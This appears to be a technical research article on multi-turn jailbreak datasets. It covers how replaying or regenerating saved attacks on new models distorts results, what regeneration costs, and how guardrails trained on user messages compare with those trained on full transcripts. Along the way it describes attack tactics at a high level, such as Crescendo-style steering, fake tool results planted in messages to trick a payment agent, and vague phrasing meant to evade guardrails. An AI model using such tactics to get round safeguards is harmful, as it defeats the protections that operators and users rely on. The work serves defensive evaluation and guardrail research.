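Merging did more damage to the quality of the harmful responses. Ha and colleagues set the threshold for success at 0.25 on a harmfulness scale from 0 to 1. The share of responses with the maximum score fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, and on GPT-4o mini it fell from 31.7% to between 15.6% and 22.9%. This may be because the target has to answer several messages in a single response, which leaves less room for detail.

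Some tactics also seemed to need a conversation. For example, telling the model to continue after a refusal worked less well in a merged prompt, which contains no refusal to continue from.

These results measure the effect of having responses in the target's context. They don't measure the value of a live attacker, because both versions use saved messages. The messages still succeeded at least two-thirds of the time when sent in order, but these 2024 models may have been easier targets than the specially defended models the red teamers had attacked.

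Other comparisons of single and multi-turn attacks give mixed results. Song and colleagues found that, with one attempt each, their multi-turn scripts succeeded more often than single prompts for the same goals. However, the single prompts came from a different attack method, and they had already selected their scripts for success. *David vs. Goliath* (2026) describes a trained attacker that tries to make an AI agent misuse its tools. Its best success rate on the hardest tasks during training was 77.4% with up to three turns and 73.1% with one. The single-turn attacker could write much longer messages but settled on short ones, which suggests that this kind of attack needs little build-up.

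### When the responses matter

Reading responses probably helps most when an attacker has few attempts and little experience with the target or the type of request. In Zhang and colleagues' test, for example, every attack was untrained and had at most ten exchanges, and the two that wrote each message during the conversation did best. Google DeepMind's attacker could start afresh as often as it could adapt, and adapting gave it almost no advantage. Training an attacker against the target also reduces its need to read responses, though SEMA-Auto's results on HarmBench suggest that some need remains.

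Much of the benefit of reading the responses seems to come from knowing whether an attempt has failed or already succeeded. That information needn't affect the wording of the next message, and a judge can also provide it for a pre-scripted attack. A high attack success rate for a response-dependent attack is therefore poor evidence that its saved messages would fail if replayed without the original responses.

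It's unclear from the published tests how closely a message has to fit the response before it. Researchers could test this by saving the messages from every Crescendo run, including the failures, and sending them unchanged to the same target in new conversations. A large fall in ASR would suggest that the fit matters, but some fall would be likely anyway, because a live attack stops when it succeeds, and chance may have contributed to that success.

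## Regenerating responses: the procedure, its cost and where it fails

Developers often want to use a saved attack with a different model from the one it was aimed at. The old target may no longer be in service, or the file may contain only the user's messages, as MHJ's public release does. There are five ways to make a usable transcript:

1. Keep the old transcript as it is.
2. Keep everything up to the last user message and have the new model write only the last response.
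3. Keep all the user messages and have the new model respond to each in turn, with its own earlier responses as context.
4. Re-run the attack, so that the attacker converses with the new model and both sides change.
5. Have a language model write both sides of a new conversation with the same goal.

The result is faithful if it is a random draw from the conversations that the same attacker would have had with the new model. How the attacker wrote the messages determines which of the five ways achieves this.

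### Which parts change with the target

The probability of a transcript is the product of the probabilities of its parts, taken in order. With A for the attacker, g for the goal and M now standing for the target's probability of giving a response, it is

$$P_M(q_1,r_1,\ldots,q_n,r_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} A(q_t\mid g,H_{t-1})\;M(r_t\mid H_{t-1},q_t)$$

A faithful transcript for a new model M′ comes from the same product with M′ in place of M and the attacker left alone.

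In a script, the attacker's terms contain no responses. They multiply to a single term S, the probability of writing that list of messages:

$$P_{M'}=S(q_1,\ldots,q_n\mid g)\;\prod_{t=1}^{n} M'(r_t\mid H_{t-1},q_t)$$

The saved script is already a draw from S, and the new model responds to each message in order, so regenerating all the responses gives a true sample. Regenerating only the last one doesn't, because the earlier responses still come from the old model.

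In a response-dependent attack, the attacker's later messages depend on the model's earlier responses. The saved second message, q₂, was sampled from A(q₂ | g, q₁, r₁), where r₁ is the old model's response. If the developer replaces r₁ but keeps q₂, then q₂ follows a response it wasn't written for, and only re-running the attack corrects this.

Suppose an attacker asks the museum's guide bot about cupboards 90% of the time if the bot has just named the clock room, and 10% of the time otherwise. The old bot names the clock room in 80% of conversations and the new one in 10%. The cupboard question then appears in 74% of the saved attacks on the old bot (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1), and regenerating the responses doesn't change that figure. But the question would appear in only 18% of attacks made on the new bot.

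The first message stays valid for a new model because the attacker wrote it before seeing any response. ActorAttack's drafted questions also stay valid until the new model gives a response that would have made the attacker revise them, such as a refusal. A developer could send the drafted questions to the new model and bring in the attacker only when it gives such a response.

In a fabricated dialogue, the attacker writes the earlier assistant lines as well as the user's. The target model generates only the final response, so regenerating that response alone gives a true sample.

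When a model writes both sides of a conversation, the product has no term for the new model. This is true even if the new model does the writing, because making up a dialogue is a different task from responding to a user. Such conversations can be useful examples for a guardrail, but they aren't evidence of how the new model behaves.

To regenerate responses to a scripted attack, the developer needs the whole script, including any questions the attacker didn't send. If the attacker stopped because the old bot gave in at the second of four questions, the file may contain only two. The new bot might refuse the second, and the attacker would then have asked the third.

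### Scripts that someone kept because they worked

A script also becomes tied to the old model if the developer keeps only the scripts that succeeded on it. With p_M(q) for the probability that script q succeeds on the old model, the saved scripts follow

$$S(q\mid g,\text{success on }M)\;\propto\; S(q\mid g)\;p_M(q)$$

so the old model is back in the attacker's part of the formula.

Suppose an attacker writes 50 scripts about clocks and 50 about bedtime stories. Against the old bot, 40 of the clock scripts and 10 of the story scripts succeed, and the developer saves those 50. Against the new bot, 20% of the clock scripts and 80% of the story scripts would succeed. Its true attack success rate (ASR) on all 100 scripts is 50%, but on the saved ones it is about 32%. If the two bots had the same weaknesses, the saved scripts would overstate the ASR instead.

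The same caution applies to high transfer rates. *SEMA* (2026), whose attacker plans all its messages in advance, reports that 91.1% of transfers from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4.1 mini succeeded on AdvBench, but the test included only scripts that had already worked on the Llama model.

OpenAI has evidence that earlier models' failures can be a poor guide to how the next model will behave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had each new GPT-5-series model write the next response in a random sample of real conversations with an earlier model. They compared the results with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", which are real prompts that had previously led a model to misbehave. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed at least 1.5-fold after a release, the random sample predicted the direction of change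 92% of the time, while the Challenging Prompts did so 54% of the time, close to chance. The two sets may also differ in other ways that affect this comparison.

Training an attacker has a similar effect even if nobody filters its output. *Not All Turns Matter* (2026) reports that an attacker trained against a gpt-oss model did well against Qwen 2.5 7B but less well against Llama 3.1 8B. Training against several models at once made the attacker more general.

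Song and colleagues tested each script on four open models and kept it if it succeeded in at least 75% of the model-judge combinations. This reduces the influence of any one model but favours attacks that work on all of them. Saving the failed scripts as well is a simpler remedy, because a developer can filter them out later.

### Four turns with a new museum bot

In one saved response-dependent attack on the museum bot, the visitor asks which rooms children like, and the old bot lists the clock room and the armour hall. The visitor asks which of those rooms has the better hiding places, and the bot chooses the clock room and mentions a cupboard. The visitor then asks what is in the cupboard, and the bot describes a locked box. Finally, the visitor asks if the prize is in the box, and the bot says yes. The developer labels the conversation "unsafe".

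The developer now sends the same four messages to a new bot. The bot responds to the first by asking how old the children are, and names no rooms. The second message refers to a list that doesn't exist, so the bot says it hasn't given one and suggests the dinosaur gallery. The third asks about a cupboard that the bot has never mentioned. The bot treats this as a possible question about the treasure hunt and declines to answer. It declines the fourth for the same reason.

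All four responses are genuine, but no attacker would have held this conversation. A live visitor would have told the bot the children's ages and steered the conversation from there. An attacker using Crescendo would have tried another question after the refusal, but a program that only replays messages can't write one.

If the visitor had read the same four questions from a card, the transcript would be just as awkward but still faithful, because the visitor would have asked those questions whatever the answers were. How smoothly a transcript reads therefore doesn't show whether regeneration was valid. Even when a question fits the regenerated response, a live attacker might have chosen a different one that also fitted.

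Real scripts also fit some models better than others. Song and colleagues had GPT-4.1 mini rate how naturally conversations flowed, from 0 to 1. Their scripts scored 0.947 with GPT-4.1 mini as the target and 0.706 with Llama 3.1 8B. Refusals may explain the gap. GPT-4.1 mini rarely refused, while the researchers describe Llama's refusals as short and say they ended the dialogue early. In one of their examples, the user thanks Llama for "the detailed information" and asks for more, and Llama replies only that it can't answer. But GPT-4.1 mini may also have given higher scores to conversations that contained its own writing.

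### How often saved questions stop making sense

The best measurement of this problem comes from research on question answering. *Ditch the Gold Standard* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2021) studied a dataset of conversations in which one person asks another about a passage of text. Researchers normally tested a model by giving it the recorded questions and the human answers to the earlier ones. When the study replaced those answers with the model's own, 23% of the questions in 100 conversations became invalid.

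Of the invalid questions, 44.0% contained a word such as "it" whose meaning had depended on the human answer. Another 39.1% no longer fit the conversation, for example because they mentioned something the model hadn't brought up. The remaining 16.9% still made sense but now had a different correct answer.

In 37.0% of the cases with an unclear reference, the model had given a different but correct answer to an open question. For example, the new museum bot might name two other popular rooms.

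The models were small by current standards and copied short answers from a passage, so the 23% figure can't be used as an estimate for jailbreaks. A chatbot's longer response is more likely to mention what the next message refers to, but it also has more chances to move to a different topic.

The researchers also tried to repair the questions automatically. Their program compared what each question referred to in the old and new conversations, and if the two differed, it put the original name into the question. It detected invalid questions with 72% precision and 72% recall. With these repairs, the best model's score rose only from 61.2 to 61.9.

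A program that repairs a jailbreak by filling in a vague reference could change the attack and make it fail, because the attacker may have left the reference vague on purpose. The swear-word attack by Russinovich and colleagues failed almost every time when "it" was replaced with the word itself.

### Keeping the old beginning

Regenerating only the last response avoids broken references, because the new model receives the old responses as part of its context. Williams and colleagues tested how much error the old responses cause. They had GPT-5.4 continue conversations begun with either GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.4, and compared how often it misbehaved in each case. The two rates differed by at most about 2.5-fold for any kind of misbehaviour.

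Differences between the test set-up and the live product, especially in the tools available to the model, caused larger errors. The worst forecast was 1.7 cases of one misbehaviour per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate after release was 35.2. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns instead of one brought no meaningful improvement.

These results are encouraging for ordinary traffic, where most users don't steer the conversation towards something the model refuses to say. Attacks are a harder case because the attacker in a saved jailbreak has often used several turns to get small concessions from the old model that the new model might not have made. Presenting those concessions as the new model's own words edits the history, which probably makes the attack look stronger than it would be in a live conversation.

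Reusing old conversation histories can also produce the wrong ranking of models. When the history contained human answers, a question-answering model called GraphFlow scored higher than one based on BERT (64.9 against 63.2). In live conversations with people, the BERT-based model answered 82.6% of questions correctly and GraphFlow 81.0%.

The old beginning is, however, the right one for testing how a new model behaves when it takes over a conversation halfway. This happens whenever a company replaces the model in a chat product and users return to their old chats.

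### New responses need new labels

In the museum example, the old conversation was unsafe both because the visitor was trying to find the prize and because the bot gave away its location. After regeneration, only the first reason applies. A developer should therefore store separate labels for the user's aim and for the content of each response. The label for the user's aim normally stays valid after regeneration, but a judge has to assess every new response.

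If the developer regenerates only the last response and wants to know how the new model behaves, the judge should label only that response. Williams and colleagues did this, so the old model's earlier misbehaviour didn't count against the new model.

A judge that worked well on the old model's responses may fail on the new one's. Song and colleagues found that a GPT judge matched human labels on 91.3% of responses from GPT-4.1 mini but on only 13.4% of those from a small DeepSeek model. Llama Guard's agreement with human labels varied less, from 77.2% to 92.6% across five models, but it labelled 60.0% of the DeepSeek model's harmless responses unsafe. Before relabelling a whole dataset, a developer should check the judge against human labels on a sample of the new model's responses.

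A judge is unnecessary if software can check the outcome. *APort Vault* (Uchibeke, 2026) tested whether attackers could make a payment agent send money to a forbidden recipient, and counted successes from the record of executed payments. Two language models also judged the transcripts, and one found 99.1% of the confirmed successes while the other found 64.4%. Most jailbreaks try to elicit text and leave no such record.

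### Replaying saved messages on other models

Russinovich and colleagues took the questions from successful Crescendo runs on several models and sent them unchanged to GPT-4 and Gemini Pro. They knowingly kept questions that referred to the original model's output, so they describe the result as a lower bound. The replay worked on most of the 15 tasks. It succeeded at least 90% of the time on both models for an election task, but almost never for two other tasks.

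Fresh runs against each model did better than the replays, which is consistent with the probability argument. But one of the two failed tasks was also hard for fresh runs on almost every model, so mismatched questions can't fully explain the failures. The test also left out runs that had failed on the original model, which probably made the replays look more effective than they were.

Song and colleagues replayed the saved messages from MHJ with one attempt per conversation. With Llama Guard as the judge, the ASR was 48.8% on Llama 3.1 8B, 40.2% on GPT-4.1 mini and 8.7% on GPT-5. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the ASR on GPT-5 was 42.2%. The choice of judge affected the results nearly as much as the choice of model, so it is unclear how much less effective the saved messages were against GPT-5.

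A regenerated transcript is also only one sample of the new model's behavior. When the researchers sent each MHJ conversation to GPT-4.1 mini ten times, Llama Guard classified 55.7% of the conversations as successful at least once. If a developer regenerates an attack once and the new model refuses, the model might still comply on another attempt.

The largest replay used live attacks on the payment agent. In 2026, Uchibeke ran a public contest with $6,500 in prizes and saved 4,371 attempts, including failures. He sent each attempt to 14 models twice, once as the last message alone and once as the full series of messages. The agent's rules allowed some recipients and forbade others in 2,809 of the attempts. Of these, 10 succeeded on at least one model when he sent only the last message, and 73 did when he sent the full series. No attempt succeeded on more than five models.

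Most of the benefit of the full series came from attempts in which contestants had written a false tool result into their own messages, making it look as if the agent had already checked the recipient. These attempts produced 111 of the 130 successes with the full series. The trick needed no particular response from the agent, since the contestants supplied the false evidence themselves. This may be why it still worked after the model was changed.

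The low success rate doesn't show that the other messages failed because they no longer fitted the conversation. Many may have failed in the contest too, and nobody ran the attackers live against the 14 models for comparison. Uchibeke founded the company that makes the payment check his study recommends, but the figures above come from runs without it.

### Three reasons to regenerate

Kim argues that even response-dependent attacks, which come with responses, may need new ones in three situations.

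The first reason to regenerate responses is a change of target model, and it is a good one if the data has to represent the new model, for example in a test of how often attacks on it succeed. A response-dependent attack then has to be re-run, because new responses under the old messages aren't enough. If the aim is only to teach a guardrail to recognise attacks, the old transcript may do, since a response that explains how to make a weapon is harmful whichever model wrote it. The guardrail might still do worse on a new model with a very different style, so testing it on some fresh transcripts would be sensible.

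The second is a change of chat format. Different models use different markers for the user's and assistant's text, but a program can replace the markers without changing the words. New text is needed only if the format adds content that the old conversation lacks, such as tool calls or a system prompt that would have changed the responses.

The third is a guardrail from a different model family than the attack's target. A guardrail reads responses rather than writing them, so a classifier built on a Qwen model can learn from conversations with a Llama model. Kim's experiments support this, since he trained guardrails from three families on the same 779 conversations. He may be assuming that a company would use a Qwen guardrail to protect a Qwen chatbot, but then new responses would be needed because the target had changed.

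### What regeneration costs

Kim estimates the cost in tokens. Let U be the average length of a user message, R the average length of a response and n the number of turns. To write its response at turn k, the model reads k user messages and k − 1 earlier responses. Over the whole conversation it reads

$$T_{\text{gen}}=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,U+\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\,R$$

tokens. Kim then trains the guardrail on the first turn, the first two turns and so on up to the whole conversation, so that it can catch an attack at any stage. This adds

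$$T_{\text{train}}=\frac{n(n+1)}{2}\,(U+R)$$

tokens. Both totals grow with the square of n. His alternative is to train on the user's messages alone, merged into one prompt, which needs no responses and takes only about nU tokens.

If U and R are both 100 tokens, a ten-turn conversation takes 10,000 tokens for generation, not counting the 1,000 the model writes, and 11,000 for training, compared with 1,000 for the user's messages alone. Kim's 779 conversations average 10.6 user turns. For these, he counts 15,745,720 tokens for the full method and 169,153 for his own, a ratio of 93.

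Kim says this ratio fits his theory, but his ten-turn example gives only 21. The difference comes from the length of the responses. Dividing the formulas gives a ratio of

$$\frac{T_{\text{gen}}+T_{\text{train}}}{nU}=(n+1)+n\,\frac{R}{U}$$

which is about 22 for 10.6 turns if U and R are equal. It reaches 93 if responses are almost eight times as long as user messages. Lengths of about 20 and 157 tokens reproduce his totals closely.

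The 15.7 million tokens also include 7.3 million for generating responses to all 779 conversations. About half of the conversations are harmless ones from HH-RLHF, which already includes assistant responses, so a developer could train on those without generating anything.

### Is the cost really quadratic?

The quadratic growth comes from processing the same text repeatedly, and developers can avoid most of that by caching the model's computations for the earlier conversation. In the ten-turn example, the model then has to process only 1,900 new input tokens (ten user messages and nine responses) instead of 10,000. It still has to relate each new token to everything before it, but this takes much less computation than processing the whole conversation again. Uchibeke's replays used 686 million tokens from caches, so the saving is available in practice.

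Training can avoid repetition too. Most language models process text from left to right, so their state at the end of the third turn doesn't depend on the fourth. A guardrail can therefore make a prediction after every turn in a single pass, which takes 2,000 tokens in the example instead of 11,000. This requires a label for each turn, but so does training on separate beginnings, since a conversation's innocent first question shouldn't be labeled "unsafe". It also requires a guardrail that can classify a conversation partway through, while the ones Kim used write their verdicts at the end.

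Kim's comparison also counts ten training examples per conversation for the full method but only one for his own. A guardrail that reads only user messages has to catch attacks early too, and training it on every beginning of a conversation would take 5,500 tokens instead of 1,000.

| Training method, ten turns | Generating responses | Training | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full conversation, every beginning separately | 10,000 | 11,000 | 21,000 |
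| Full conversation, cached and in one pass | 1,900 | 2,000 | 3,900 |
| User messages, every beginning separately | 0 | 5,500 | 5,500 |
| User messages, in one pass | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

Compared like for like, the full conversation costs about four times as much as the user messages alone in this example, and both costs grow in proportion to the number of turns. With the longer responses in Kim's data, the ratio would be about 17. Using only the user messages is clearly cheaper, but by much less than a factor of 93. This comparison doesn't measure whether a guardrail loses accuracy without the responses.

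### What a re-run adds

These figures exclude the judge. In Uchibeke's replays, the two judges used 47.4% of all input and output tokens, so checking the results took nearly as many tokens as producing them.

A re-run also has to run the attacking model. Each successful round of Crescendo takes one call to that model, one to the target and three to judges. Ten such rounds take 50 calls, only ten of them to the target. Each refused question adds three more calls.

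One run per goal is rarely enough, because the attacker's and target's responses both vary between runs. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) describes 20 Crescendo runs for each combination of model and goal. Each run has up to ten turns and ten retries, so a single goal can take up to 400 responses from the target. The automatic scores didn't always match the researchers' judgment of success, so the researchers carried out five of the attacks by hand to make sure they worked.

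A re-run against a stronger model may also produce few successful attacks. Zhang and colleagues measured an 18.3% success rate for Crescendo against GPT-5. At that rate, one run on each of 100 similar goals would yield about 18 harmful conversations. If the developer saves the refused turns that Crescendo deletes, the other 82 would still show what an attacker tries when a well-defended model keeps refusing.

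## Guardrails trained on user messages alone and on whole transcripts

A developer can avoid regenerating responses by training a guardrail on user messages alone, but that guardrail will miss any attack that only the responses reveal. Kim tested whether leaving out the responses reduces accuracy. His best result suggests that it doesn't, but his other results are less encouraging.

### What each guardrail has to read

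A guardrail trained only on user messages needs labels that describe the user's aim, because the messages can't show what the target model did. Pre-scripted jailbreaks suit this kind of guardrail best, since most of their messages make sense without the responses.

Training a response guardrail requires real responses, each with its own label. One label for the whole attack is not enough, because a successful jailbreak usually contains several harmless responses before the harmful one, and a failed attempt may contain only refusals. The guardrail's input doesn't include the user's next message, so regenerated responses are as useful as the originals once a judge has labelled them.

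A guardrail trained on whole transcripts needs conversations in which the user's messages and the model's responses fit together as they do in real ones. Anthropic's exchange classifier also needs training data that keeps each response with its question.

### Training on lists of user messages

Kim fine-tuned three open guardrails with about 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Nvidia's Nemotron Safety Guard and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. His 779 training conversations all had at least eight user messages. The 385 unsafe ones came from Gibbs and colleagues' coded scripts and from Anthropic's collection of red-team attempts, and the 394 safe ones came from HH-RLHF.

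For the baseline, he trained each guardrail on full conversations. For his method, he removed the responses and merged the user's messages into one of the three layouts Ha and colleagues used for attacks. He trained each version three times with different random seeds.

The test used 2,037 attack dialogues from SafeDialBench, a benchmark by Cao, Jing and colleagues (2025). The table gives each guardrail's average recall.

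| Guardrail | Full conversations | Bulleted list | Numbered list | Code layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 54.9% | 93.8% | 33.6% | 30.6% |
| Nemotron | 99.0% | 67.6% | 87.8% | 82.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 75.1% | 24.1% | 24.5% | 17.2% |

Kim's abstract highlights Qwen3Guard, whose recall rose from 54.9% to 93.8% when the responses were dropped. Recall did not improve in any of the other eight comparisons. In its best layout, Nemotron lost 11 percentage points, and Llama Guard lost about 51.

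The method does let the guardrail run with much less compute, because the average test conversation shrinks from over 3,000 tokens to fewer than 300. Most of the text in these dialogues is in the responses.

The missing responses can't explain all of the differences, because the bulleted and numbered lists contain the same messages. Changing only the list markers moved Qwen3Guard's recall by 60 points. Recall also fell sharply when Kim trained on all three layouts together. Qwen3Guard caught 31.4% of attacks in the bulleted layout, down from 93.8%.

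Kim concludes that a single layout gives the guardrail a stronger signal. But the guardrails may have learned something about the layout instead of learning to recognise attacks. Either way, a developer can't assume that the best layout for one guardrail will work for another, or even for a new version of the same one.

Kim also chose each guardrail's best layout from its results on the test set. Choosing the layout on one set of conversations and measuring recall on another would be a fairer test.

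### Attacks without any harmless conversations

Cao and colleagues built SafeDialBench to score chat models, so it was a strange choice for testing a guardrail. Its 4,053 dialogues are in Chinese and English and cover fairness, legality, morality, aggression, ethics and privacy. Annotators wrote the user messages, and GPT-4, Doubao or ChatGLM replied. The attacks are response-dependent because the annotators read each reply before writing the next message.

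The annotators ended a dialogue when it was long enough, typically three to ten turns, or when the attack had clearly succeeded or met a firm refusal. Some dialogues therefore contain an attempted jailbreak but no harmful response. Kim counts all 2,037 of his test dialogues as unsafe, which is right for a guardrail that detects attempts. But a guardrail that judges the assistant's behaviour should pass a dialogue in which the assistant refused everything, so some of the full-conversation baselines' "misses" may be correct decisions. Kim doesn't report recall separately for successful and failed attacks, so we can't tell how many.

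The test set also has no harmless conversations, so we can't use it to measure the false-positive rate. Without that rate, we don't know whether Qwen3Guard became better at recognising attacks or just more likely to flag any conversation.

Kim measured false positives only for Llama Guard, in a single training run, on Longturn MHJ, a small set of 102 attacks and 93 harmless conversations. Llama Guard caught 98.0% of the attacks and flagged one or two harmless conversations, depending on the layout. But it caught no more than a quarter of the SafeDialBench attacks on average.

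The source of the harmless conversations may explain the gap. Wu, Wang and Liao (2025) point out in *Active Honeypot Guardrail System* that MHJ has no safe inputs, so the 93 harmless conversations probably came from another dataset. Llama Guard may have separated the two datasets by style or topic. The training data had a similar weakness, since only the unsafe half contained coded scripts.

Kim divides the test set into violence, fraud, illegal activities, hate, sexual content and self-harm, which aren't SafeDialBench's own six areas, and he doesn't explain how he assigned the dialogues. The overall recall figures don't depend on these categories, but anyone trying to repeat the experiment would need to know how he made the assignments.

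### Three identical baselines

The full-conversation version of Qwen3Guard had the same recall, 54.9%, in all three training runs. Identical recall on 2,037 dialogues would be very unlikely if the training had varied, and Llama Guard's three baseline runs ranged from 65.8% to 91.5%. Perhaps the same model was tested three times, or the training had no effect on Qwen3Guard's verdicts. Either way, the 39-point improvement may reflect a problem with the baseline as well as the benefit of the new method.

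The three successful Qwen3Guard runs also used different seeds from every other version, and Kim doesn't say why. He reports that their recall isn't significantly different from the Nemotron baseline's (p = 0.12) and concludes that the two match. The same paired test on his published run-by-run figures gives p ≈ 0.03, which would normally count as a significant difference in Nemotron's favour. Whichever p-value is right, three runs are too few to show that two methods are equally good.

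Kim also doesn't name the model that wrote the responses in the baseline's training data. Gibbs and colleagues' scripts contain no responses, so a model had to write them. If it mostly replied that it didn't understand the code, the full conversations would have taught the guardrails little about harmful responses. The experiment used only one set of responses, and better ones might have produced a stronger baseline.

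### The same questions about a puppet show

Kim acknowledges that his method may miss signals in the target model's responses, such as the model beginning to comply with a harmful request. No amount of training can fix this, as a pair of museum conversations shows.

In both conversations, the visitor asks what the children could do this afternoon, then which room it is in, and finally exactly where in the room. In the first, the bot has suggested a puppet show and says the puppets are by the window in the armour hall, which is safe. In the second, the bot has suggested looking for the treasure-hunt prize and says the prize is in the cupboard in the clock room, which breaks the museum's rule. A guardrail that reads only the visitor's messages receives the same text both times, so it must give both conversations the same label and be wrong about one.

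More generally, let u be the user's messages and p(u) the share of conversations with those messages that are unsafe. The best a user-turn-only guardrail can do is choose the more common label for each u. Its lowest possible error rate is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min\bigl(p(u),\,1-p(u)\bigr)\right]$$

where the average is over all the conversations it receives. For the museum pair, p(u) is one half if both conversations are equally common, so the error rate can't be lower than 50%.

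How much this matters depends on what the label "unsafe" means. If it means that the user is trying to get forbidden content, p(u) is close to 0 or 1 for most messages, and the unavoidable error is small. If it means that the target produced the content, p(u) is the attack's success rate. For a script that works 40% of the time, a guardrail trained only on user turns would misclassify at least 40% of the conversations, and that percentage would change with every new target. Such a guardrail can therefore learn to detect attempts, but it can't reliably identify which ones succeeded.

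Even the user's aim is sometimes unclear without the responses. The visitor's "it" could refer to the puppet show or the prize, and only the bot's response shows which. Crescendo's messages often refer to the target's responses in this way. Such attacks are the hardest to reuse on a new model, and they are also hard to recognise from the user's messages alone.

Kim didn't test his guardrails against attackers who know how they work. Such an attacker could keep the messages vague and let the target supply the revealing details. In the bulleted layout, an attacker might also start lines with hyphens to make one message look like several.

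Some rules for chatbots govern only the response. In *BARRED*, Mazza and Levi (2026) trained guardrails on a customer-service rule that requires a particular redirect message after a user repeats the same message three times. The user's messages show whether the rule applies, but not whether the bot followed it. Another of their rules forbids revealing employees' GPS coordinates. However a user asks for them, the bot breaks the rule only if it reveals them.

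### Where the responses in training data come from

Developers of recent guardrails have often had language models write the responses as well as the user's messages. Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) did this for conversations in *UNIGUARD*, a paper on training one guardrail for many kinds of input. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and presented each in several forms, including a single prompt, a conversation, and a record of an AI agent using tools. Only 496 came with an assistant response. They generated the conversations with a version of GLM-4.7-Flash that had its refusals removed, because a normal model might have declined to write the unsafe ones.

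They instruct this model to write 5 to 12 messages in total, with each user message responding to or building on the assistant's previous response. The label must depend on the assistant's behaviour, so a risky request alone doesn't make a conversation unsafe. The user messages therefore fit the assistant's responses and the label fits the outcome, which is often not true of a replayed attack.

But no real target wrote the responses, so they don't show how the protected model would behave, and they may not resemble its responses in length or detail. Pham and colleagues' conversations average 275 tokens, less than a tenth the length of the SafeDialBench dialogues in Kim's test. The model is also instructed to remove dangerous operational details where appropriate. This makes the data safer to handle, but it might give a guardrail fewer examples of responses that contain those details.

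On three tests with unfamiliar kinds of input, the finished guardrail, UniGuard-0.6B, improved on the F1 score of the model it started from by an average of 45 points. F1 combines recall with the share of flagged cases that are unsafe. The conversations contributed little to the improvement. When Pham and colleagues removed them from the training data, F1 fell by at most 0.34 points on any test. Removing the agent records lowered F1 by about 4 points on two of the tests.

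Pham and colleagues suggest that the conversations added little because guardrails already handle such formats fairly well. Another reason may be that the tests cover agents and custom policies, and none is a collection of multi-turn jailbreaks. The result therefore doesn't show that conversations are unnecessary for detecting such attacks. It's also unclear how many conversations the training data contained, because one table lists 1,000 and another 2,000.

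Mazza and Levi also had a model write whole dialogues, then had other models debate the labels. An "advocate" always defends the proposed label, and a panel of judges can change their votes over several rounds. If the judges don't all agree with the label, the generating model rewrites the dialogue and the debate starts again.

In one example, a customer asks whether adding bets raises a possible payout, whether adding them lowers it, and whether removing them lowers it. The intended label was that the customer hadn't repeated the same message too often, but one judge classified all three as the same question. The generating model removed the second question and added an unrelated one at the end, which made the label clear.

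A developer can edit an invented dialogue like this because no real conversation took place. If the developer changed a message in a transcript from a live attack, the target's next response would still answer the original message.

Training with Mazza and Levi's method raised the accuracy of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, on the repetition rule from 52% to 96% across 158 human-labelled dialogues. The larger GPT-5 mini reached 94% without any training, so the main gain was getting similar accuracy from a smaller model. The judges' reading of a rule also becomes part of the data, and if they all misread it in the same way, the debate won't reveal the mistake.

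Ant Group's *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026) describes guardrails for AI agents, trained on data from 74 open models. They check user requests and agent responses separately, with separate data for each. The developers deliberately left out risks that can't be detected from a single message or response. This makes the guardrails fast and easy to deploy, but they aren't designed for attacks whose intent is spread over a conversation.

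*SingGuard-NSFA* applies the same restriction to one of its tests. For some examples, it extracts the risky input from a multi-turn record as a single request, and it keeps only those requests whose risk is visible on its own. The largest guardrail's F1 score of 91.29% on this test is therefore weak evidence of how well it detects gradual attacks.

### One label per conversation or one per turn

*Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) notes that some datasets label every conversation with a jailbreak attempt as a jailbreak, while others include only the successful attempts. A developer who combines the two without relabelling them will teach a guardrail that refused attempts are sometimes unsafe and sometimes safe.

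Labels for each turn let a developer train a guardrail to intervene before the end. In the same paper's set-up, the detector gives the conversation a risk score after every turn and raises an alert at the first turn t for which

$$s_t > \tau$$

where s_t is the score and τ is a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches attacks earlier but interrupts more innocent users.

The label for a response can depend on how much of the conversation the judge reads. *SafeDream* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks early, used three classifiers to label each turn from the response alone. This keeps the labels independent and prevents a harmless response from being labelled harmful because of earlier turns. But if a visitor asks whether the prize is in the cupboard and the bot answers "Yes, it is", the response looks harmless on its own. To label short confirmations like this correctly, the judge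 must also read the question.

*SafeDream* argues that guardrails that check each turn separately can detect an attack only after harmful content has appeared. This is true of a guardrail that reads only the responses and flags the harmful ones. A guardrail that checks the user's message before the target responds could detect the attack earlier, although it may miss a well-disguised message.

Developers also need a rule for turning the scores for individual turns into a verdict on the conversation. Cao and colleagues score each response from 1 to 10, take the lowest as the dialogue's score, and count anything below 7 as a successful attack. For guardrails, *SafeDream* uses the highest risk score of any turn. Both rules make sense because one harmful response is enough to do damage, but they make long conversations more likely to be flagged by mistake.

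If a guardrail wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless turns and its errors are independent, it will flag about 1.5% of harmless three-turn conversations but about 9.5% of those with 20 turns (1 − 0.995²⁰). In practice, errors probably cluster in certain conversations, which would reduce the second figure. The false-positive rate measured on short conversations can still be far lower than the rate on long ones.

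### Labels for the attacker's tactics

Labels that describe harm, such as "weapons" or "fraud", are of little use for the early steps of a gradual attack, because those steps aren't harmful yet. Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, in *Guarding the Guardrails*, therefore label the user's technique. Their categories include role-play, false claims of authority, and "incremental poisoning", in which the user gradually introduces problematic material.

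In one study, 48 students attacked a small Italian language model, and the researchers labelled the resulting 1,364 conversations by hand. Most conversations have more than one label because the students often combined techniques. Only 185 attacks succeeded. The average conversation has about three user messages, so the collection is more informative about short attacks than long ones.

Giarrusso and colleagues tested whether the list of jailbreak techniques helps with detection by giving GPT-5 only the user's messages from 91 successful attacks. GPT-5 recognised 65.9% as jailbreak attempts without the list and 78.0% with it. With the list, it caught 13 attacks it had previously missed, but missed two it had previously caught. This is some evidence that a general-purpose model can detect many attacks without reading the responses.

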